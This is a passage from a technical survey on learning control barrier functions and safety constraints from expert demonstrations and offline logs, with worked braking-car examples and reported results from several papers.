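Deriving a barrier by hand is difficult for most systems. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from trajectories in which an expert never violates the constraint. They assume that the designer knows $f$ and $g$. With $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$, the training loss is

$$\|\theta\|^2 + \lambda_s\!\sum_{\text{safe}}[m_s - B(s_i)]_+ + \lambda_u\!\!\sum_{\text{unsafe}}[B(s_i) + m_u]_+ + \lambda_d\!\sum_{\text{log}}\big[m_d - q(s_i,a_i)\big]_+,$$

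$$q(s,a) = \nabla B(s)\cdot(f(s)+g(s)a) + \kappa B(s).$$

The first term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The next two push $B$ above a margin $m_s$ at safe states and below $-m_u$ at unsafe ones. The last term enforces the rate condition with a margin $m_d$, using the expert's actions.

A log of safe driving contains no unsafe states, so the method creates them. It draws a small ball around every logged state, samples points from a thin layer surrounding the union of those balls, and labels them unsafe, which requires no actions. The learned safe set then stays inside the demonstrated area, and if that area satisfies the constraint, so does the safe set. However, harmless states outside the demonstrations also count as unsafe. The method also leaves states close to the layer out of the safe term, because a smooth $B$ needs some distance to fall from $m_s$ to $-m_u$.

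Using the expert's actions in the last term is convenient, but it can penalize a valid barrier, because the rate condition requires only that some action satisfies it, and the expert may have taken a different one. Suppose an expert coasts at 50 m and 20 m/s before braking hard. For $B = 10d - v^2$ and $\kappa = 1$, coasting gives $q = -200 + 100 = -100$, so the loss penalizes the barrier even though braking at 2.5 m/s² would have satisfied the condition. Robey and colleagues therefore advise that experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set.

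### What the proof needs

The loss checks $B$ only at sampled points, so the proof must cover the gaps between them. Let $L_B$ be the most that $B$ can change per unit of distance between states, and $L_q$ the same for $q$ with the action held fixed. The theorem requires that:

- every point in the unsafe layer has a sample closer than $m_u/L_B$, which makes $B$ negative throughout the layer;
- the balls around the retained safe states have a radius of at most $m_s/L_B$, which makes $B$ non-negative inside them;
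- every state in the demonstrated area has a logged state within $m_d/L_q$, which makes the rate condition hold everywhere in that area.

At the nearest logged state, $q$ is at least $m_d$. Moving a distance $\epsilon$ away lowers $q$ by at most $L_q\epsilon$, which is no more than $m_d$, so $q$ stays nonnegative and the expert's action at the logged state still satisfies the rate condition.

On the car's true boundary, full braking gives $q = 0$, which leaves no room for the margin $m_d$. The method can therefore certify only a smaller set, where the car has some braking force to spare.

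Sampling density is the bigger obstacle, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used a spacing of about 1/60 and confirmed every condition. Covering a unit square at that spacing requires about 3,600 points, while a six-dimensional unit cube requires about 47 billion. Fewer samples are needed if the demonstrations stay in a small part of the state space, but the proof then covers a smaller region. In the two-dimensional test, the constraint only required both coordinates to stay at or below 1, but the certified set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40.

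They also trained a neural barrier for a six-dimensional problem in which two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. They trained one version on data from an existing collision-avoidance controller and another on data from people flying the aircraft in a browser game. In tests from every chosen starting position, both versions kept the aircraft apart, although a hand-derived barrier let them pass closer together. The unsafe samples came from the known separation rule, and the evidence for safety is experimental.

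### Errors in the model and the sensors

A real controller rarely knows $f$ and $g$ exactly or sees the true state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, assume instead that the designer has models $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ with error bounds $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$, and a state estimate $\hat s$ with error bound $\Delta_s$. Their condition subtracts the worst effect of each error:

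$$\nabla B\cdot(\hat f + \hat g a) + \kappa B - \|\nabla B\|\,(\Delta_f + \Delta_g\|a\|) - C\,\Delta_s \ \ge\ 0,$$

evaluated at $\hat s$, where $C$ bounds how fast the other terms change with the state.

For the car at 50 m, setting $\Delta_f = \Delta_g = 0.1$ with perfect state estimates raises the minimum braking from 2.5 to 2.9 m/s². At 40 m, it rises from 5 to 5.7, which the car can't deliver. So $10d - v^2$ is no longer a valid barrier, and the designer needs one with a smaller safe set.

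They also choose the unsafe states differently, because sampling a layer around the data is difficult in many dimensions. Their algorithm finds each state's $k$ nearest neighbors in the log, then counts how many other states' neighbor lists each state appears on. States at the edge of the data appear on few lists, and the algorithm relabels them as unsafe. In their driving test, they set $k$ to 200 and relabeled 40% of the demonstrated states, all of which the expert had passed through safely.

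That test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a conventional lane-keeping controller as the expert. The barrier was trained on data from a left turn on one course. With exact state information, the filter had one collision on a course not used in training. A second version estimated the car's distance from the lane's center line from dashboard images, but still received the exact speed and heading error. This version strayed further from the lane's center than the expert, which had full state information. The theorem requires upper bounds on how fast several terms change, and for this version Lindemann and colleagues simply set those bounds to about 1. They acknowledge that satisfying every condition may be impossible in practice.

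### Adding failed runs and unlabeled states

Methods that learn only from safe demonstrations discard crashes, which provide the most direct information about the safety boundary. But crash data directly show only that the state at impact was unsafe, even though the crash may already have been unavoidable at earlier steps.

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels states from collision-free runs as safe and collision states as unsafe, but initially leaves the nine steps before each collision unlabeled. During training, an unlabeled state is labeled safe if some action leads to a next state that resembles the labeled data and that the learned barrier function $B$ already classifies as safe. Otherwise it is labeled unsafe. This labeling starts only after the first tenth of training, when $B$ has become somewhat reliable.

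An auxiliary network, the actor, is trained to find the action that raises $B$ the most without leading to an unfamiliar state. The loss enforces the rate condition for the actor's action instead of the logged one, which fixes the problem with the coasting expert and allows the log to come from several mediocre controllers. But the actor is also a new source of error, because a feasible state is labeled unsafe if the actor misses the action that would have kept the system safe.

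Training can also collapse by shrinking $B$ toward zero everywhere, which shrinks all the penalties even though the network still violates the constraints. To prevent this, the loss divides $B$ by its average over a fixed sample of safe states.

The test on a real robot used 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians, 25 of them from deliberately failed runs. Each method then made 30 runs:

| Controller | Successful runs |
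|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' barrier | 28 |
| Standard neural barrier | 14 |
| Potential-field controller | 24 |
| ROS1 navigation software | 24 |
| ROS2 navigation software | 26 |

The gain over the standard neural barrier is large, but the two-run lead over ROS2, a widely used robotics package, is too small to be good evidence of an advantage. Both failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways that didn't appear in the log. The robot's top speed was 0.22 m/s, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on faster robots.

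At run time, this controller samples actions, discards those whose predicted next state is unsafe or unfamiliar, and picks the remaining one that makes the most progress toward the goal. If none remain, the published algorithm returns an error. An engineer would have to add a fallback, such as stopping, and check that it is safe.

### V-OCBF

The barrier methods so far all use a dynamics model during training. V-OCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, learns the barrier from logged transitions and $h$ alone. Its recursion is

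$$B(s) = \min\{-h(s),\ \max_a B(s')\}.$$

This is the recursion for the safety value with the sign reversed, so the intended exact solution is $B = -V_h$. For the car, $-V_h = d - v^2/10$, which is the barrier $10d - v^2$ divided by 10. Dividing by 10 does not change the rate condition, so both barriers give the same filter.

Because the undiscounted recursion has spurious solutions, V-OCBF trains on Fisac and colleagues' discounted version. It replaces the maximum over actions with expectile regression on the logged transitions, using the target

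$$y = -(1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\min\{-h(s),\, B(s')\}.$$

A high $\tau$ favors the safest logged outcomes. Unlike FISOR, V-OCBF has no separate network for state-action values, so it can overrate an action because of a lucky transition. Consistent with this risk, the cost on three velocity-limited robots was zero at $\tau = 0.9$ but positive at $\tau = 0.99$, reaching 0.27 for Hopper. Tayal and colleagues also attribute the increase to random disturbances.

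The filter still needs $f$ and $g$ at run time to predict how each action changes $B$. V-OCBF learns them by fitting a control-affine network to the logged transitions, but does not use them to train the barrier because the network could introduce unlogged actions. The filter can still select unlogged actions. If no logged driver braked harder than 3 m/s², the network's prediction for 5 m/s² is a linear extrapolation.

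**Results.** The main test is a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around one obstacle. The log contains random steering from 1,500 starting states. The barrier methods filter a policy that imitates the log:

| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation without a filter | 48.9% |
| Imitation with Robey and colleagues' barrier | 92.5% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% |
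| The same, with exact dynamics in the filter | 99.5% |
| Imitation with a barrier trained through the learned dynamics | 94.6% |

The filter accounts for most of the safety, since it reduces the policy's crash rate from half of episodes to fewer than 2%. Robey and colleagues' barrier is meant to learn from expert demonstrations, so testing it on random steering data takes it outside its intended setting.

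Expectile learning seems to matter less here. With $\tau = 0.5$, which is plain averaging, V-OCBF was safe in 96.5% of episodes, more than any competing method. The paper gives $\tau = 0.9$ as the setting for its main experiments, which yielded 97.7% in the sensitivity test, but the reported 98.3% matches the result for $\tau = 0.99$.

The accuracy of the dynamics model has a moderate effect on safety. Training the dynamics network for a quarter of the usual steps tripled its prediction error and lowered the safety rate from 98.3% to 96.3%. On a boat-navigation task with a current, V-OCBF was much safer than FISOR, with 97.6% of episodes safe compared with 85.8%. However, about one episode in 40 was still unsafe, which is far from satisfying a hard constraint.

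### The gap in the one-step guarantee

Tayal and colleagues prove that an action satisfying the rate condition keeps the next state in the safe set, provided that the barrier and its rate of change are exact. Satisfying the condition at every step would then keep the system safe forever. They state that the trained network is not a verified certificate, because errors in the barrier and the dynamics model violate the assumption of exactness.

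Discounting breaks it even without network error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 s, the exact discounted $B$ for the car at 20 m/s reaches 0 at about 35 m instead of 40 m. Solving the training target for the next value under full braking gives

$$B(s') = \frac{B(s) - (1-\gamma)d}{\gamma} \approx \frac{0 - 0.01\times 35}{0.99} \approx -0.35.$$

Even the best action takes $B$ below zero, so the controller cannot stay inside the learned set. A designer can check for this in the log by looking for states just inside the boundary where even full braking, or its equivalent, violates the rate condition.

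### Barrier or safety value?

The negative of an exact safety value, $-V_h$, is a barrier wherever it is smooth enough. Under the safest action $V_h$ never rises, so $-V_h$ never falls, and the filter has a solution throughout the feasible region for any positive $\kappa$. A valid barrier need not come from an exact safety value, however. It may cover only part of the feasible region, which makes it easier to find by hand or from a few demonstrations. A designer can also check its conditions state by state, without following a trajectory to its end.

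The methods differ in what the designer must supply:

| Method | Safety information | Dynamics model in training | Dynamics model at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | safe demonstrations | exact | exact |
| Lindemann and colleagues | safe demonstrations | approximate, with error bounds | the same |
| Yu and colleagues | safe runs and crashes | robot's own motion | the same |
| V-OCBF | $h$ at each logged state | none | learned |
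| FISOR | $h$ or a binary cost | none | none |

A filter also depends on the slope of $B$, whereas a candidate check such as FOCAL's needs only the sign of $Q_h$. V-OCBF therefore needs a graded $h$, such as a distance or the amount by which a robot's speed exceeds its limit, rather than FISOR's binary labels. With binary labels, the exact undiscounted $B$ is 1 at every feasible state, so its slope is zero and the filter permits every action up to the boundary.

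When the program has no solution, V-OCBF relaxes the rate condition by a slack $\delta$ and adds $\lambda\delta^2$ to the objective. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments. But a quadratic penalty also gives up some safety even when the condition could be met without slack. If the policy proposes coasting at 40 m and 20 m/s, the relaxed program with $\lambda = 0.001$ brakes at only 3.1 m/s², although 5 m/s² is available and necessary. With $\lambda = 1$, it brakes at 4.997 m/s².

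A safer approach is to solve the strict program first and relax it only if it fails. In that case, the controller should ignore the policy's proposal and take the permitted action that minimizes the slack. For the car at 30 m, that action is full braking. The controller should also record each failure of the strict program, because a failure means that the state is infeasible, the barrier requires more than the actuators can deliver, or the learned barrier or model is wrong.

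## Inferring constraints from demonstrations without safety labels

Some logs contain only competent behavior, with no record of what the experts were avoiding. If the designer knows the experts' goal, such a log is still evidence about the constraint. For example, a driver who passes up a faster route probably has a reason to avoid it.

### Cheaper trajectories that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay formalize this inference in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). They assume that the designer knows the dynamics, the action limits, the start and goal, and the quantity that the expert minimizes, such as time or path length. If a demonstration is optimal, any trajectory that meets the known requirements with a lower value of that quantity must break a hidden constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

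Their algorithm samples cheaper trajectories and divides the state space into cells. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The demonstrations and the cheaper trajectories then give the conditions

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1,$$

and an integer-programming solver looks for assignments that satisfy all of them. The second condition says little about a long trajectory, since any one of its cells could be the unsafe one. The algorithm therefore also varies short pieces of a demonstration and holds the rest fixed. If changing a single state makes the trajectory cheaper, that state must be unsafe.

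In a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle, four demonstrations left 256 possible unsafe sets. Adding the shorter paths that the expert had not taken reduced this to three. Two cells stayed undecided because no shorter path passed through only one of them. At least one of the two had to be unsafe, but it could have been either or both.

The algorithm finds the cells that are certainly unsafe by marking each cell as safe in turn and rerunning the solver. If no assignment fits, the cell must be unsafe. Like other grid methods, this works only in low dimensions.

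### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the grid with a neural network and the sampling with reinforcement learning. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the constraint $\hat c$ fixed and train a policy $\pi_k$ for each task $k$ to maximize reward while keeping its expected total of $\hat c$ within a limit.
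2. Hold the policies fixed and choose the constraint that penalizes them most relative to the experts:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \sum_k \big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of $c$ under $\pi$, and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert for task $k$. The first policy has no constraint, so it might drive straight through an obstacle that the expert went around. The second step penalizes the obstacle, and the next policy has to find another route.

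A constraint learned from a single task tends to forbid too much. Policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, visit every reachable state, so the second step gains by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues tested the remedy, which is to learn one shared constraint from several tasks, on a four-legged robot in a simulated maze whose walls it could walk through with a penalty. Demonstrations for one task produced spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

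Identifying the constraint exactly takes far more data. For a finite problem, Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce every expert's reward. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves would need 400 such policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks yield a constraint under which policies are, on average, about as safe and rewarding as the experts. Like a cost budget, this average guarantee still allows some violations, which a hard constraint forbids.

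### Experts with unknown rewards

A designer often doesn't know what each driver wanted. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, summarize each expert policy $\pi_i$ by its feature expectations $\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, the expected discounted totals of quantities such as speed or a crash indicator. They assume that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features and that every expert stays within the limit on each cost. Their method, CoCoRL, allows a new policy if its features are a weighted average of the experts':

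$$\mathbf f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbf f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The policy's total cost is then the same weighted average of the experts' costs, so it can't exceed a limit that all the experts stay within. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the original set, some choice of rewards and constraints would make all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe.

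These limits are cost budgets, but the argument also covers hard constraints. If a cost is positive for violations and zero otherwise, and no expert violates the constraint, every expert's total cost is zero. Their average is also zero, so the new policy violates the constraint with probability zero. But the features must be able to express the violation. Distance and speed alone wouldn't work for the braking car, because no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere in front of the wall and positive behind it.

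In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left or right at an intersection and used them to train a policy for going straight. Every policy the optimizer found inside the allowed set was safe, and about 200 demonstrations were enough for high returns. When it found no such policy, the car stopped before the intersection. Kim and colleagues fairly object that a learner restricted to mixtures of past behavior may do very badly on a new task, but the maximality proof means that avoiding this problem takes extra knowledge, such as the experts' rewards.

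### The inferred set is the infeasible region

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that the constraint-inference game recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set is larger than the failure set itself, such as a wall that the expert avoids. Control theorists call it the backward reachable tube of the failure set, and it contains everything outside the feasible region.

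Their first step compares an expert who must never enter the failure set $\mathcal F$ with one who must never enter the tube:

- A policy that never enters $\mathcal F$ never enters the tube either, because failure would then follow whatever it did.
- A policy that never enters the tube never enters $\mathcal F$, because the tube contains $\mathcal F$.

The two constraints allow exactly the same policies, so they have the same best policy. Safe demonstrations therefore can't reveal which constraint the expert had in mind.

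The second step shows which set the game selects. Qadri and colleagues analyze an idealized version that needs only one round:

1. A learner with no constraint maximizes reward plus entropy, so it visits every state with positive probability.
2. The expert maximizes the same objective under the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube with positive probability and no state inside it.
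3. A perfect classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's has the output
$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$
where $\rho$ is the visiting frequency.
4. This output is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the forbidden set is exactly the tube.

Suppose the braking car's drivers want to reach the wall quickly but must not hit it. At 20 m/s, they never come closer than 40 m. The unconstrained learner is sometimes 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a state that never appears in the drivers' data. The classifier marks that state as forbidden, even though the car has not hit the wall and $h$ is −30. It marks 30 m at 10 m/s as allowed because the drivers' data include that state. With enough starting positions, the boundary follows $v^2 = 10d$.

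Chou and colleagues, by contrast, call a cell certainly unsafe if it is unsafe under every explanation of the log. One such explanation is that only the wall is forbidden, so with accurate data and a fine enough grid, the certainly unsafe cells can't include the car at 30 m.

The proof depends mainly on the expert covering the whole feasible region, since the classifier forbids any state the expert never visits. Real experts don't cover it all, but Qadri and colleagues point out that several tasks can cover it jointly if they share the same dynamics and constraint. The proof also needs a perfect policy optimizer and a perfect classifier. A trained classifier needs a cutoff, which can cause it to classify a feasible state as infeasible if experts rarely visit that state. Trajectories must also be long enough for an unavoidable failure to happen. If a recording stops when the car is at 30 m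 and 20 m/s, an infeasible state looks safe. The paper defines the tube for the most harmful disturbance, so an expert who meets milder ones may pass through part of it unharmed.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. Both had a nominal forward speed of 0.6 and faced a disturbance that could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while the other was limited to 0.7 for both. The agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, and the other at only 0.1. For each version, they trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs, ran Kim and colleagues' method, and computed the true tube with a conventional solver.

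The inferred sets resembled the computed tubes. The less agile car had a larger tube around the same obstacle, while the agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint because it often used agile systems. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the experts' coverage.

### Using the set on the same car

Recovering the tube is an advantage for the car that produced the log, because the inferred set already works as an infeasible region. An engineer who still wants a safety value can set $h$ to 25 inside the set and −1 outside. The state at 30 m and 20 m/s then has a positive $h$ immediately, so discounting is unlikely to make it look safe despite the coming crash.

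*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) tested a similar use by labeling simulated states with an inferred constraint and training a barrier function on the labels. The inferred labels gave collision rates of 0% for a simple point robot, 0.2% for a pendulum and 1.8% for a car, close to the rates with true labels. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the rate was 17.1%, compared with 1.5% with true labels, so for some systems the inferred constraint is evidently far from the theorem's perfect classifier.

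### Moving the set to a car with other brakes

The tube depends on the dynamics, so the same set misleads on a different car. The table shows what happens when an engineer uses the boundary inferred from cars that brake at 5 m/s²:

| New car's brakes | True boundary at 20 m/s | Effect of the inferred boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | accepts the car at 50 m, which then hits the wall at 12 m/s |
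| 5 m/s² | 40 m | correct |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | forbids 20 m of usable road |

The engineer can correct the dangerous error by treating the inferred set as a new failure set and computing a safety value from the weaker car's transitions. This moves the boundary to 80 m, the correct distance. A car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from there follows $v^2 = 5d$, so it never enters the inferred set, where $v^2 > 10d$.

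In this kind of transfer, from a moderately agile system to a less agile one, Qadri and colleagues assume that the old tube lies inside the new one. If so, a policy that stays outside the new tube also avoids the old one, so recomputing gives exactly the new tube. They expect the result to be too conservative, but this argument and the braking car example both show otherwise.

Recomputing can't recover the usable road for the car with better brakes, because the inferred set doesn't distinguish the wall from states that were dangerous only for the old car. Qadri and colleagues suggest gathering demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the forbidden states that are in every inferred set. If the cars differ only in their brakes, this intersection is the set for the car with the best brakes, so it comes close to the wall only if that car can stop almost instantly.

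*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) reports that its learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. This is compatible with the tube result if those agents could stop or turn quickly.

### Inference from safe data alone

The game trains new policies in every round, which normally requires a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that instead uses a dynamics model fitted to the safe demonstrations. It relies on the earlier argument that a trajectory better than the expert's must violate a constraint. CF-KKT adds noise to the expert's actions over a short window, simulates the result in the model, and scores each variation by its reward in the window plus an estimate of later reward. It treats variations that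 score higher than the expert as synthetic examples of violation. A second loss term favors constraints under which the expert's own actions are optimal.

If the expert is optimal and all the estimates are exact, a variation that beats the expert must violate the constraint within the window. Exact future values are minus infinity where no safe continuation exists, so the ideal method would discard a variation that coasts from 40 m to 30 m. The learned estimate comes from the expert's returns and has no data at 30 m and 20 m/s, so it may well give that state a high value. The method then labels the variation as a violation. This error is useful for the same car, because a hard constraint must exclude that state anyway.

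Zhang and colleagues trained policies offline on five simulated robot tasks, using constraints learned by CF-KKT and by ICSDICE, an offline method that needs data from possibly unsafe policies as well as demonstrations. Compared with ICSDICE, CF-KKT reduced the average number of violating steps by 35% to 97%. The number per 1,000 steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 in one ant task and from 82.3 to 15.3 in another. These improvements are large and were achieved with safer data, but none of the figures is close to what a hard constraint requires. CF-KKT also needs a known reward and a model that stays accurate slightly away from the demonstrations.

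### What demonstrations cannot determine

If two constraints differ only in places that no expert visits, the demonstrations give no way to tell them apart. In Yang and Sibai's point-robot test, the experts' paths clustered around a central obstacle. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but it also covered the obstacle-free area farther out.

An expert can also have no reason to enter an area, whether or not it is safe. If the expert minimizes path length and drives in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so the log gives no evidence about whether a ditch or a parking lot beside the road is safe. Chou and colleagues leave such areas undecided, while the game forbids them if its learner enters them. Chou and colleagues also prove that, even for a known obstacle, only an outer shell as thick as the longest possible step can be identified as unsafe with certainty.

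Mistakes about the expert's objective also distort the inferred constraint. Suppose drivers approach the wall from 100 m at 20 m/s and never brake harder than 3 m/s² because harder braking is uncomfortable, but the designer assumes that they care only about time. They stop after 8.3 seconds, while full braking at the last moment would take 7. The faster approach therefore appears forbidden, and the inferred boundary moves from 40 m to 67 m.

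Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect experts by treating a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than $1/(1+\delta)$ times that of the demonstration. With $\delta = 0.2$, the threshold here is 6.9 seconds, so the 7-second approach is no longer ruled out. If $\delta$ is large, few trajectories count as certainly unsafe, which leaves little to learn from. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) instead infers each expert's preferences together with the constraints they share. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines reward and safety in a single action value. This method accepts some potentially unsafe steps in exchange for more reward, so it suits a hard constraint poorly.

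To find out what lies in an area the expert never visited, the designer needs demonstrations of a task whose fastest route crosses that area, not more demonstrations of the same task. If the expert drives through, the states along that route are feasible for that car. If the expert takes a detour, something there is worth avoiding, though it may only be a rough road.

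## When the logs never reach the safety boundary

FISOR and similar methods learn the boundary of the feasible region by tracing violations back to the states that led to them. Many real logs contain no violations, such as a delivery robot hitting someone, because it would be unacceptable to cause them just to collect training data. Training on such a log seems to go well because every loss falls as expected, but the resulting policy has no safety constraint.

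### The safety value when every label is safe

Suppose every logged state has $h = -1$, FISOR's label for a safe step. Setting $V_h = -1$ everywhere gives each logged transition the target

$$(1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma\max\{-1, -1\} = -1.$$

Every $Q_h$ is then −1, and so is their expectile, so $V_h = -1$. The constant −1 therefore solves both of FISOR's equations. It is also the only solution on the logged states if the last state of each episode also has the value −1, because the discounted update is still a contraction when an expectile replaces the minimum.

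With these values, FISOR's weight for a logged action becomes

$$w(s,a) = \exp(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)).$$

When no logged state carries the violation label $M$, the condition $Q_h \le 0$ excludes nothing and the objective for infeasible states never applies. Training then reduces to plain reward maximization near the logged behavior. Changing $M$ has no effect, and picking the lowest $Q_h$ among 16 candidates doesn't help because only network error determines which one is lowest. Lagrangian methods fail similarly because the cost critic predicts zero everywhere and the multiplier falls to zero.

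A graded $h$ leads to the same classification. Let $\bar h \le 0$ be the largest $h$ in the log, and suppose $V_h$ is at most $\bar h$ in every logged state. The target is an average of $h(s)$ and $\max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}$, neither of which exceeds $\bar h$, and an expectile never exceeds its largest input. The updates therefore keep $V_h$ at or below $\bar h$ in every logged state, and the solution they converge to satisfies the same bound. If no logged car came closer than 5 m to the wall, $V_h$ is at most −5 in every logged state, so all of them count as feasible.

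A graded $h$ does have one advantage over binary labels, which give the network only a constant to extrapolate. If the drivers never braked harder than 2 m/s², the best value their actions support is $v^2/4 - d$, ignoring discounting. A network that extrapolated this formula would put the boundary at 100 m for a speed of 20 m/s, which is cautious but usable. But training does not guarantee that a network will extrapolate the right formula.

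If every logged drive ended with the car at rest, the network is correct to classify all the logged states as feasible, because a safe stop followed each one. Its errors are in states the drivers never visited. A policy rewarded for speed may coast a little longer than any driver did and end up 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The network's output there is probably close to −1, as it is everywhere else.

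Xue, Yuan and colleagues demonstrate this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle and must not cross a line on either side. When they trained FISOR on a log without violations, its value function could not separate feasible from infeasible states. The policy pursued reward, drifted away from the logged states and often crossed the lines.

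### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

Collecting a larger log does not reveal a car's braking limit if the drivers never reach it. Suppose they never brake harder than 2 m/s², and consider two cars that are identical except that one can brake at up to 3 m/s² and the other at up to 5 m/s². Both cars respond identically to every command in the log, so the log is equally likely under either car, whether it has a thousand transitions or a billion.

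The two cars have different feasible regions, however. An algorithm that receives the same log must return the same boundary for both, apart from any randomness of its own. If that boundary is below 67 m at 20 m/s, it accepts states from which the weaker car is certain to crash. If it is 67 m or more, it excludes at least 27 m of road that the stronger car could use. A car whose brakes stop at 2 m/s² fits the log equally well:

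| Strongest braking | Fits the log? | True boundary at 20 m/s | Impact speed if the algorithm puts the boundary at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | yes | 100 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | yes | 67 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | yes | 40 m | stops at the wall |

Only 100 m is safe for all three cars. The logged actions alone are enough to justify that distance, but any closer boundary requires an assumption about the brakes.

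The log can also fail to show what counts as a violation. If the cost column is all zeros and no car came within 5 m of the wall, the log would be the same whether the forbidden zone began at the wall or 4 m in front of it. A remedy therefore has to supply both the constraint and the system's behavior under actions outside the log. More data helps only if it includes something new, such as harder braking.

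Two experiments with FISOR suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. When Zheng and colleagues cut the whole log to a tenth of its size, FISOR became slightly less safe but still met the cost limit. When Xue and colleagues kept the safe data and cut only the violations to a tenth, FISOR's average cost rose to about seven times the limit. The experiments used different sets of tasks, but the contrast is large.

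### Interventions and truncated episodes

The logged states can also be infeasible. Xue and colleagues give the example of a robot whose operator stops the recording whenever the robot gets close to an obstacle. The last recorded state satisfies the constraint, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

Suppose a supervisor stops the braking car's run at 30 m and 20 m/s. Every logged state has $h = -1$, and the log lacks the crash that would have revealed the danger. Some programs treat the last transition as the end of the episode and set its target to $h$, which is −1. Others use the network's estimate of $V_h$ for the final state. No logged action starts from that state, so the estimate comes from neighboring states, whose values are all near −1. Both methods therefore classify the final state as feasible.

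An episode that ends because of a time limit leaves the same gap. The engineer can fill it by working out how the episode would have continued. For the car, the stopping distance is enough. If $v^2 > 10d$ in the last state, the engineer can label that state as a violation, and the recursion will use the label when it evaluates earlier states. Deleting the last few seconds of each interrupted episode doesn't help, because the algorithm then treats the new last state as safe.

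Sometimes the supervisor takes the controls instead of ending the run. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a person watches the learning program and overrides its actions before it reaches a catastrophic state. A takeover can be the best data in the log because it shows a successful rescue, but only if the log records the supervisor's action. Suppose the program commands coasting at 45 m, the supervisor brakes fully, and the log stores the program's command. The log then pairs coasting with a sharp drop in speed, and the algorithm learns that coasting at 45 m is safe.

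A rescue can also rely on help that the policy won't have. If a safety cable helps to stop the car within 30 m, the car decelerates at 6.7 m/s², which is more than its brakes alone can deliver. The log then makes an infeasible state look feasible, and it contains no later crash that would correct the error.

Interventions are useful evidence if the log marks them. The 2018 paper cites earlier work that trained a classifier on human input to detect unsafe states. A simpler option is to set $h$ to 25 wherever a supervisor stepped in, which changes the constraint to never needing a rescue. The learned boundary then depends on the supervisor's caution as well as on the brakes. A nervous supervisor who steps in at 70 m makes 30 m of usable road off limits.

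### How PROCO supplies the missing violations

PROCO, Xue and colleagues' method, adds information from outside the log. It takes a log of safe transitions, a written description of the constraint and, if available, up to 100 unsafe transitions. It produces artificial violations from these in four steps.

1. **A dynamics model.** Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from the logged transitions. PROCO keeps the five that do best on held-out data.
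2. **A cautious cost function.** A language model reads the description of the constraint and of the sensor readings, then writes a short program that labels a state safe or unsafe. Its instructions ask it to count near-violations as unsafe.
3. **Simulated steps.** Starting from logged states, PROCO applies the current policy's actions with some added noise and predicts the result. It keeps only the simulated trajectories that contain a violation. It also relabels the original log with the cautious cost function.
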